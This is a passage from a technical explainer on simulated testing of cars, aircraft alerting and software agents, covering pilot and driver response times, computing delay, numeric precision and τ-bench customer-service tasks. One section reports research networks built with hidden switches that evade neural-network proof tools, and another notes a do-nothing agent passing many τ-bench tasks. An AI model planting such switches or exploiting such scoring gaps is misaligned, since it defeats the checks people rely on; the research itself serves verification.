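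Testers can avoid Boeing's omission by simulating the original fault. Feeding a false angle into the simulated sensor triggers the stick shaker and the other alerts, so testers can observe how pilots cope with all the effects at once. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany such a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA-industry study had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

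The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports. Nobody can know whether a fuller simulator test would have led Boeing to a different classification, but it would at least have shown the pilots what a failed sensor looks like from the cockpit.

### How pilots respond to collision warnings

TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X was developed to replace, also depends on an assumed pilot. Its software expects the pilot to begin obeying a first instruction after 5 s, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Simulations use the same figures as a standard pilot, and the pilots in the ACAS X failure search had the same five-second delay. For a later instruction, the standard pilot takes 2.5 s. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* gives the acceleration in that case as 0.35 g for urgent changes, such as a reversal from climb to descent, and 0.25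 g for the rest. (RA stands for resolution advisory, the technical term for an instruction.)

For example, suppose TCAS tells the pilot of a level aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 20 s before it would meet another aircraft at the same altitude. The standard pilot waits 5 s, takes about 3 s to reach the required rate and gains 336 feet. A delay of 10 s reduces the gain to 211 feet, and a delay of 15 s reduces it to 86 feet, which is below the 100-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision.

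Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, compared the assumption of full compliance with 80,955 encounters that radars in the United States recorded between 2008 and 2016. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 s. This test is lenient, since TCAS instructions call for 1,500 feet per minute, but pilots passed it in only 56% of encounters. They obeyed 77% of instructions to descend and 44% of instructions to climb. When descending to land beside another aircraft on a parallel runway, they obeyed 7% of instructions to climb.

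Ignoring an instruction is often reasonable. A pilot may have the other aircraft in sight, and an earlier analysis of US radar data found that 51% of TCAS instructions concerned aircraft already safely separated. However, a pilot used to unnecessary instructions may also ignore a necessary one. The FAA warns, in guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that late or reluctant responses could cancel the protection TCAS provides.

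*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), which used radar recordings from core European airspace, also concluded that pilots often do not fly the instructions correctly. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that the measured rate depends on the method. Far fewer pilots are found to ignore an instruction or go the wrong way under one of the two methods, but overall compliance is low under both.

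Replacing an assumed compliance rate of 100% with the average rate does not fully correct the model. Suppose a pilot's response makes no difference in 50 encounters and prevents a collision in another 50. If 76% of pilots respond in the first group and 56% in the second, the average is 66%. A simulation that applies 66% everywhere predicts 50 × 0.34 = 17 collisions, but the true number is 50 × 0.44 = 22.

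Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters and analysed those that suited their model. They ran the simulation once with a 66% response rate for every encounter and once with rates that varied by situation but had the same average. Collision risk was 21% higher with the varying rates when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did.

The true difference may be smaller. Londner and Moss took their response rates from everyday encounters, in some of which the pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore TCAS. They then applied those rates to simulated head-on encounters, where real pilots might respond more often.

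Testers can also simulate operators who disobey instructions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated a revision of TCAS in more than eight million simulated encounters, including some in which one pilot ignored the instruction. In the same revision, the designers replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level Off, Level Off", because pilots had misunderstood the original and responded in the wrong direction (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018).

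### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeover times in cars mostly with volunteers in driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The overall average was 2.72 s, but group averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s.

They also compared conditions within the same studies:

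| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver has more time to respond | 1.35 s longer |
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 s longer |
| Driver has closed eyes before the request | 1.19 s longer |
| Driver takes over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| Request includes a sound instead of being visual only | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect. The first row shows that a long takeover time does not necessarily mean the driver could not have acted sooner, since people with time to spare often check the mirrors or adjust their seat first.

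Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe warning time, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. The averages also leave out participants who never responded.

In the more recent review, which covers 100 articles, Liang and colleagues consider how much warning a car should give. Recommendations based on experiments range from 5 to 15 s. Many researchers have used 7 s for distracted drivers, but some found that drivers still understood the situation poorly after that time. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 s and the recommended warning left a further 6.00 s.

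At 15 m/s, this would move the takeover request from 60 m to 130 m before the hazard. The 6 s is an average of recommendations based on different criteria, so it does not guarantee safety. A driver who sees no danger can also mistake a much earlier request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs further testing. It also requires the car to judge the driver's condition correctly.

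### Supervisors who were not watching

Participants in a takeover study know that researchers are watching them, whereas crash investigations show how people behave after they have come to trust a system in everyday use.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to intervene in an emergency, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone.

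Two crashes in 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. In San Antonio, a Ford using it hit a stationary vehicle at about 74 mph and killed the other driver. According to Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*, the Ford driver spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen. He received two alerts to watch the road in the last 30 seconds but never braked.

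The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. The car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit stationary vehicles, killing two people, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. The driver was drunk and distracted by her phone.

Skores (2026), in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away in either of the two crashes. The NTSB concluded that the drivers relied too much on the automation and that Ford's driver monitoring failed to detect glances away from the road. Ford pointed out that the investigators had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise.

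Overreliance also undermines the common practice of estimating crash rates by multiplying the car's miss rate by an attentive driver's. Suppose a car misses one stationary vehicle in 10,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. Multiplying the two gives one crash per million stationary vehicles. If drivers trust the system so much that they look away 30% of the time, the figure is at least 30 per million, although the car's miss rate is unchanged. Testers therefore need to measure the driver's attention while the automation is running, preferably after months of use.

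A driver can also make matters worse by intervening. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). A model in which the driver either brakes or does nothing cannot represent this crash.

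Condon also describes a separate federal investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas. It began with crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the software failed to alert drivers to take over. The operator model should therefore not assume that the driver always receives a request to take over.

### Remote assistants

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it contacts a remote assistant when it cannot resolve a situation. The assistant sees the car's camera images and typically suggests a route or answers a question, while the car keeps control of steering and braking. The Zoox car that drove into smoke reversed with a remote assistant's help.

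A remote assistant cannot prevent a collision that is two seconds away, so the car has to handle emergencies by itself. Testers need to model what happens afterwards, including the wait for an assistant, the delay in the images, a lost connection and bad advice. With a delay of 0.5 s, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s is 0.7 m from where the assistant sees them. The assistant also depends on the car's sensors, so smoke that hides a fire engine from the car's cameras hides it from the assistant.

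Waiting times are easy to underestimate. Suppose five assistants look after 100 cars, each car asks for help once an hour on average, and each request takes two minutes. The assistants can handle 150 requests an hour, so if the 100 requests arrive independently, the average wait is under half a minute. But if a storm floods several streets and 60 cars ask for help at the same moment, the last of them waits 22 minutes for an assistant.

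A test that simulates one car and one available assistant cannot reproduce this queue. Testers should simulate the whole fleet in events that affect many cars at once, and check where each car waits. A car that stops in its lane and waits for help may be safe on a quiet street, but it can block a fire engine or stand in rising water.

### Behaviour in simulators and in real danger

Testers can put real people in a simulator instead of modelling the operator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these participants may feel less need to act quickly because nobody can get hurt.

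The gap between simulator and road figures is consistent with this. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, whereas Zhang and colleagues found 2.72 s, mostly in simulators. However, the two sets of drivers and situations differed, and drivers in the manufacturers' cars may have been watching the road more closely than volunteers who had been given another task.

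Other evidence supports simulators. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover times between simple desktop simulators and the most realistic set-ups. However, only five of the 45 studies in the most realistic group used a real car, so this result is weak evidence about real driving. Londner and Moss provide a closer comparison, in which pilots obeyed 40% of TCAS instructions during parallel approaches in a simulator study and 45% in radar recordings. Pilots often have good reason to ignore the instruction in this routine situation, so the agreement may not extend to an imminent collision.

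People can also perform better in a simulator than they would in real use. Most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined tested each participant under several conditions, and drivers responded one second faster to the second takeover request than to the first. A car owner may go months without a takeover request and then get one while drunk or half asleep. In the braking example, a one-second difference is enough to change the result from a pass to a collision.

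Simulator results can therefore err in either direction, so testers cannot correct them by adding a fixed margin. Comparisons between designs are more reliable than absolute times. If drivers in a simulator respond sooner to a sound than to a warning light, they will probably do so on the road too. For response times and the share of people who never respond, testers should use records from real operation wherever they exist.

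Where such records are missing, testers can instead report the slowest response that the system tolerates, which is 2.9 s in the braking example. Regulators can then ask what evidence the manufacturer has that its drivers respond within that time, and what the car does when a driver doesn't.

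## Modelling the computer and the machine

A slow computer can turn a pass into a collision just as a slow driver can. In the braking example, the car takes 0.2 s from sensor signal to braking and stops 5.9 m short of the pedestrian. At 15 m/s it covers those 5.9 m in about 0.4 s, so that is all the extra delay it can afford. If the total delay is 0.7 s, the car travels 10.5 m before braking and has 14.5 m left. It then hits the pedestrian at:

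√(15² − 2 × 7 × 14.5) = 4.7 m/s (17 km/h)

Developers run most simulated tests on workstations or servers. The deployed computer may be slower, share its processor with other programs and use less precise numbers. The brakes, motors and tyres also respond to commands with a delay.

### Simulators that wait for the computer

Many simulators run synchronously. They advance the world by a fixed step, such as 0.05 s, send the new camera image to the driving software, and wait for a command before taking the next step. No simulated time passes while the software computes. A car whose network takes 0.7 s to compute a command therefore brakes after 0.05 s in the simulator and stops with 8.2 m to spare.

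Waiting keeps the speed of the test computer from affecting the result, but it also means the test does not account for delay. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, point out that Bench2Drive inherits this behaviour from CARLA, the driving simulator it runs on.

A comparison in *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect. Under the standard Bench2Drive protocol, the paper's own system scores 80.30 and takes 0.11 s per decision, while UniDrive-WM scores 79.31 and takes 2.5 s. A car at 15 m/s travels 37.5 m in 2.5 s, yet the scores differ by only about one point.

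Testers can add the computing delay back into a simulation by applying the previous command for a set time before the new one takes effect. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this simple method, with delays between 50 and 200 ms. Ji and colleagues developed a real-time version of the CARLA procedure to measure how computing time affects safety, comfort and efficiency.

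### Streaming evaluation

Open-loop tests of detectors can hide delay in the same way. The usual test compares each output with the frame from which the detector computed it, however long the computation took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed streaming evaluation, in which the video keeps running while the detector computes. At every frame, the test compares the latest finished output with the objects' positions in that frame.

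Suppose a detector takes 0.7 s and a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.4 m/s. By the time the detector reports the pedestrian's position, the pedestrian has moved about 1 m, and the reported outline may no longer overlap the person.

Li and colleagues tested an accurate detector with this delay on street video at 30 frames per second. Its average precision, a score for finding and locating objects correctly, fell from 38.0 in the usual test to 6.2 in the streaming test. A detector fast enough to process every frame scored only 6.0 because it was much less accurate. The best single detector took 0.057 s per frame, longer than the interval between frames, and scored 12.0. Better scheduling and a program that predicted each object's movement helped raise the score to 17.8.

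The detectors and the graphics processor are now old, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems, but the method is still in use. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends it to detectors that estimate positions in 3D, and lets testers adjust the delays to the hardware. But streaming evaluation is still an open-loop test, so it cannot show whether a late detection leads to a collision.

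### Delay on the deployed computer

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much delay changes between a laboratory and a vehicle. They timed five driving models on an electric van's onboard computer, which had the same model of graphics processor as their laboratory workstation. The table gives the median computing times in seconds.

| Driving model | Laboratory | Van, model running alone | Van, all usual programs | Van, display tools closed |
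|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| WAM-Flow | 0.78 | 0.90 | 2.66 | 1.21 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 4.53 | 2.01 |

Three of the five models ran more than 10% slower in the van even with nothing else running. Most of the further slowdown came from programs that display information on a screen and have no part in driving. Testers who time only the driving model would miss this competition for the processor.

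Computing time is only part of the delay. While DriveVA drove the van, its network took 1.03 s to run, but 1.50 s passed between capturing the newest image and finishing the plan. Preparing images, passing messages and waiting for the next frame took up most of the difference. Because the van followed each plan until a new one arrived, the plan it was following was typically based on an image 2.26 s old.

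The researchers allowed at most 1.2 s from image to plan, then let the models drive a 143 m route at up to 4 m/s, with a safety driver ready to take over. DriveVA and ReCogDrive exceeded the limit and completed none of their five trips each. Three models that met it completed four, five and five of their five trips. ReCogDrive exceeded the limit by only 4 ms, which cannot explain its failures, so the comparison is weaker evidence that delay causes failure than it first appears.

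A better test adds delay to a single model. LTF, a faster model, completed all five trips at its normal delay of about 0.8 s, all three with an extra 0.5 s, and all three with an extra 1.0 s. It failed on both trips with an extra 2.0 s. The test covered only a few trips by one van on one route. The delay that can be tolerated also depends on speed, since a 1 s delay means 4 m of travel on this route but 15 m in the braking example.

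### Late frames and missed deadlines

A simulation that uses an average delay can miss collisions, as can one that uses an average response time for human drivers. Suppose the braking car's total delay is 0.25 s for 98% of frames and 0.7 s for the rest. A simulation that uses the average of 0.26 s passes every time, but the real car collides whenever the frame that should trigger braking takes 0.7 s.

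Slow frames may also coincide with difficult scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning takes longer for some images than others. With the display tools closed, its median calculation time was 2.0 s, but one calculation in twenty took about 3.5 s or more. If testers draw each delay at random, independently of the scene, they can underestimate how often long delays occur in complicated street scenes.

Missing a deadline slightly can cause a much longer delay. Suppose the brake controller accepts a new command every 0.1 s. If a network takes 0.11 s, it misses the first opportunity, and the controller doesn't accept its command until 0.2 s. The overrun of 0.01 s delays braking by 0.1 s, during which the vehicle travels 1.5 m.

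The outcome also depends on what the controller does while it waits. It can hold the last command, such as a fixed steering angle, or keep following the last planned path using fresh measurements of speed and position. Huang and colleagues tested the first option in CARLA with a deadline of 0.5 s. SimLingo, a model that needs about 0.6 s, collided on 80% to 90% of routes. In another simulated test, they froze the camera images in bursts of up to 1 or 3 s but kept supplying fresh speed and position. Collisions stayed close to the normal rate.

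Tests on the van did not clearly confirm this difference. At walking pace, DriveVA needed three takeovers in 6.1 minutes when the controller followed the planned path and four in 7.4 minutes when it held the last command. These rates are almost the same, and a rater attributed only one of the seven takeovers to old commands.

### Wrong timestamps

The software can compensate for a known delay by predicting how far everything has moved, but to do so it needs to know when the sensor took each measurement. A simulator usually has one clock and timestamps every signal exactly, whereas a real car may have several clocks, or may timestamp an image only when it reaches the computer.

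If an image arrives 0.1 s after the camera took it and is stamped with the arrival time, the braking car's software calculates that the pedestrian is 25 m away when the distance is already 23.5 m. In a bend, there is also a sideways error, because a car turning at 20° per second rotates by 2° in 0.1 s, which shifts an object 25 m away by about 0.9 m. The software may then place one pedestrian in two positions, one from the camera and one from the lidar.

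Engineers can measure the error in a camera's timestamps by switching on a lamp in front of the camera at a known time and comparing that time with the timestamp of the first image that shows the light. They can then add the same error to the simulated timestamps.

### Reduced precision

Engineers often store a network's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster and uses less energy. A common choice is to convert 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Ji and colleagues give the usual formula for converting a number x:

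q = clip(round(x/s) + z, −128, 127)

Here s is the step size, z shifts the scale, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With s = 0.1 and z = 0, the number 0.34 becomes 3, which the computer reads back as 0.3. The number 20 would become 200, which is out of range, so the computer stores 127 and reads it back as 12.7.

Engineers choose the step size by running the network on sample data and recording the smallest and largest values. Ji and colleagues used 256 frames from the Bench2Drive simulator. If a real street produces larger values than any of those frames, the network clips them, and a simulated test will not reveal this clipping. The researchers kept some sensitive calculations at higher precision. They report that driving accuracy stayed at its original level and that several changes together made the system more than six times faster. This evaluation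 also took place in simulation, so anyone who deploys such a network should also run the converted version on real images.

### Adding the same numbers in another order

Even without a change of precision, two computers can get different results from the same network. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits after each addition, and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1,004, rounds to 1,000, and so does the second. The result is 1,000.
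- (4 + 4) + 1,000: the first sum is 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

If the software brakes when the total exceeds 1,005, only the second computer brakes. Real computers keep many more digits, but the same thing happens. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. With 64-bit numbers and suitable rounding, the result is 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1.

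Neural networks add up thousands of products, and graphics processors split these sums into parts that they compute at the same time. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding error, can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. In an ordinary network the resulting differences in output are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when an output lies close to a threshold.

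### Proofs that do not hold on the deployed computer

Proof tools for neural networks give bounds for an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. Szász and colleagues proved that a bound that is correct for the ideal network can be wrong for the deployed one, and then built networks to demonstrate it.

Researchers added a hidden switch to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version of the switch calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. The result determines whether the network answers normally or wrongly. The altered networks were right on 98.11% of test images at one precision and on 0.11% at the other.

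Other switches depended on the order in which numbers were added. With the same graphics processor and library, one network was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues checked the networks with eight proof tools, some in more than one configuration. Every tool detected the easiest order switch, four detected a harder one, and none reliably detected the hardest. All eight missed the precision switch. The hardest order switch never came on in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, so the failure the tools missed there was possible but had not been observed.

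The researchers designed these networks to deceive, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary networks fail in this way. The result matters most when the tester does not fully trust the network's supplier. To make a proof cover the deployed network, Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations on the deployed computer and calculating the bounds with the same order, precision and rounding, but they do not offer a tool that does this.

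### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because a number was too large for its format. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains where the number came from and why the tests missed the problem.

Two identical inertial units measured Ariane 5's attitude and movement, one active and the other a back-up. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This allowed a quick restart after a late halt in the countdown on Ariane 4, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5.

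The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The value stayed below the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignition command, the conversion failed in the back-up unit, which shut down as specified. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 s later.

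The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

Engineers knew that seven variables could cause such an error. They protected only four, to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this with trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

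The engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, with much of the real equipment connected. Software models stood in for the two inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units, but decided against it in 1992 for four reasons:

- engineers considered the units fully tested on their own;
- the test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for them;
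- a real unit could not simulate its own failures, whereas a model could;
- the units worked in steps of 1 ms and the simulation in steps of 6 ms.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found these reasons technically valid but concluded that it would have been better to keep the real units in the test, even with less accurate signals. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software on an ordinary computer with the actual trajectory, so a software-in-the-loop test could also have found it. The test would have needed both the unit's own software and Ariane 5's trajectory, because the same software would have passed on Ariane 4's.

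### Actuators, motors and tyres

An actuator takes time to turn a command into force or movement. The braking example assumes that the brakes reach 7 m/s² at once. If the deceleration builds up evenly over 0.4 s, the stopping distance grows from 19.1 m to 22.0 m, and the car still passes. It would also pass with 0.3 s of extra computing delay and brakes that respond at once. With both delays, it needs 26.5 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at 4.6 m/s.

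A simple actuator model moves the simulated wheel or brake towards the commanded position at a rate proportional to the remaining distance. This model has only one number to fit, which may not be enough. *DrivingBench* (2026) reports tests in which vision-language models, AI models that process images and text, drove a real Toyota Corolla. The steering took a median of 1.9 s to complete 90% of a change when the car was rolling, but 4.0 s from rest, because the power steering turned the wheels only once the car moved. A simulator fitted to the rolling car would make a vision-language model that keeps stopping to think look better than it is, because it would leave out the slower steering after each stop.

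The car also kept moving under its current command while the model computed the next one. OpenAI's Astra typically took 4.9 s from its previous request to its next driving command, and Anthropic's Fable took 22.2 s. With Astra, the car had typically driven about 4 m since the latest image the model had received.

A motor produces less torque as it speeds up. Suppose a walking robot's motor can deliver 30 N·m at standstill, falling linearly to zero at 20 rad/s. At 15 rad/s it can deliver 7.5 N·m. If a low battery reduces both the standstill torque and the top speed by 10%, it can deliver only 4.5 N·m at 15 rad/s. A simulation that always allows 30 N·m can show the robot catching itself with a fast step when the real robot would fall.

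Robot-learning researchers deal with inaccurate models in two main ways. Some record how a real motor responds to many commands and train a small network to reproduce the response inside the simulator. Others vary motor strength, friction and delay at random during training, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of values. The second method can make a robot more tolerant of variation, but testers still need measurements to show whether the real machine lies within that range.

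Delays differ widely between robot models too. Huang and colleagues timed six models that control robot arms and found computing times from 0.03 s to 0.39 s. In their driving tests, they tried three add-on programs meant to compensate for a slow model by planning in parallel. Two failed before completing a route, and with the third the car collided on every route.

Tyres grip by slipping slightly. Under hard braking the force rises with slip, peaks, then falls as the wheel locks, so a model with a fixed maximum force can fail to reproduce a skid. Brake pads, joints and tyre tread also wear, but engineers usually fit the simulator to a new machine. They can check the effect of wear by giving new and high-mileage vehicles the same brake and steering commands on a track, then refitting the model to the worst vehicle that maintenance rules still allow on the road.

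### What hardware-in-the-loop tests add

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator has to keep up with the real controller, so it cannot wait for a slow command. Each kind of test exposes different errors:

| Error | Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller too slow under load | Hidden if the simulator waits | Exposed if all usual programs run | Exposed if all usual programs run |
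| Number too large for its format | Exposed if the code keeps that format and the inputs are realistic | Exposed if the inputs are realistic | Exposed if the inputs are realistic |
| Delay inside the camera | Only as modelled | Hidden if images bypass the camera | Exposed only if the real camera is in use |
| Slow brakes or steering | Only as modelled | Only as modelled, unless connected | Exposed |
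| Worn tyres | Only as modelled | Only as modelled | Exposed only if fitted |

Hardware-in-the-loop tests run in real time, so a ten-second scenario takes ten seconds on each controller. This is too slow for a search that needs millions of runs. Testers can run the search in software first, then use the real controller to repeat the runs that failed or barely passed.

A controller on a laboratory bench may also behave better than one in a car. It stays cool and has a steady power supply, while a processor in a hot car may slow down to avoid overheating. Testers can heat the controller and lower its supply voltage, but they have to know which conditions to reproduce.

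### Feeding measured delay back into the simulator

Testers can combine the speed of software tests with the timing of the real computer by measuring the delay once and replaying it:

1. Install the final software on the deployed computer and start every program that normally runs beside it.
2. Record the time from the capture of each image to the moment the brakes or steering respond, over many scenes and at high temperature.
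3. Keep the delays in sequence, with a note of the scene, so that slow periods stay together.
4. In the simulator, let the world continue for the recorded delay before each new command takes effect. Until then, the simulated controller does whatever the real one does while it waits.
5. Repeat some runs with the real controller and compare when the car starts to brake.

The measurement has to cover the whole chain. Huang and colleagues note that a network's computing time alone can be enough to reject a system but not to approve it, because the real delay is always longer. The measurement also has to be repeated after an update, since one model became 13% slower when they retrained it by adding small extra components.

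Testers can also raise the delay until the car fails, which in the braking example happens at a total of 0.6 s. If the longest delay recorded on the deployed computer is 0.55 s, the car passes every run, but a frame just 0.05 s slower than that could make it fail.

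## Building simulated tests for software agents

Testers of software agents use the same three kinds of model as testers of cars. Most current agents combine a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) with tools it can call, such as a booking database or a web browser. The environment model consists of mock websites, files and services that replace the real ones. The operator model is usually another language model that simulates the customer. The platform model covers what developers put around the agent's language model, including its prompt instructions, tools and permissions.

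A simulated test can give false confidence in an agent if it differs from the conditions the agent will meet in real use. Suppose an agent has to refund a £200 hotel booking. In the test, the customer gives the correct booking number, the mock payment service confirms the refund at once, and the agent passes. A real payment service may make the refund but time out before confirming it, and if the agent then tries again, the customer receives £400. A real customer may give the number of a different booking, or the agent's real account may only allow refunds up to £100.

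### How τ-bench runs and scores a task

One widely used test of customer service agents is τ-bench, which the software company Sierra launched in June 2024. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An airline task runs as follows:

1. The test program loads a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.
2. The agent receives the airline's rules and 12 tools, six that read the database and six that change it.
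3. The language model playing the customer receives a goal and some personal details, which the agent cannot see.
4. The two exchange messages, and the agent calls its tools, until the conversation ends.
5. The program compares the final database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for any information the task requires.

In one task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, or to cancel and rebook if a change is impossible. The customer booked a basic economy ticket about 21 hours ago. The rules forbid changing such tickets but let customers cancel them within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book a new one. The agent fails the task if it changes the ticket directly, even though the customer gets the right flight.

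τ-bench also measures whether an agent succeeds every time in repeated runs of a task. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs, independently, will succeed four times in a row only 41% of the time.

The scoring is weak on tasks where the agent should change nothing in the database. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does never replying. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, on 18 March 2026, with user-contributed fixes to the existing tasks.

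### What the mock services leave out

*T1-Bench* (2026) also uses mock tools and a simulated customer, here for searches, bookings, changes and cancellations. Its tools work on fixed data, so testers can give every agent the same offers and compare the results. But with fixed data, the last seat never sells between the search and the booking unless someone writes that event into the task.

Simulated tests usually don't model the passage of time either. The simulated customer and the agent take turns, and the customer waits as long as the agent needs, much as a synchronous driving simulator waits for the car's computer. An agent that takes 40 s to answer can therefore score as well as one that takes 2 s, although a real customer on the telephone might hang up.

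The simulated environment can also include the customer's own equipment. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has a mock phone with 30 functions, such as switching off aeroplane mode. The agent has to talk the customer through the repair, and it passes if the phone ends up in the required state, for example with a working connection. Success rates were around 20 percentage points lower than when the agent controlled the phone itself.

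The mock phone also makes the simulated customer more reliable, because its answers about the phone have to match the phone's actual state. Barres and colleagues report that the customer had an error rate of 16% in the telecom tasks, including 6% critical errors. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the figures were 40% and 12%. Even a 16% error rate matters when testers compare two agents whose scores differ by a few points. The rate is lower in the telecom tasks partly because the designers had the customer act only when the agent asks, so the test leaves out customers who change a setting unprompted and make the fault worse.

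### Simulated customers compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated customers differ from real people. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 throughout.

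The simulated customers differed from people in communication style, in how much information they gave, in how they handled uncertainty, and in how they reacted when something went wrong:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Style: messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Style: messages with polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information: names, numbers and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
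| Clarification: messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Reaction: messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one retail task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed a name and postcode, got an authentication error, tried again, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and confirmed the order politely. The person's conversation took eight turns, and GPT-4o's took three.

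The evidence on reactions is the weakest of the four because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in all of a customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. Testing with that model would therefore underestimate the agent's failure rate, at about 22% instead of 36%.

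### The similarity index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compare the simulated value M with the human value H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o's polite messages, for instance, score 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) = 48. Averaging the scores within each of the four groups of behaviour gives D1 to D4. The index is then:

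USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval]/6

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rate with a simulated customer differs from its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates in each band, and average these differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent match the ratings people gave in a survey after the conversation.

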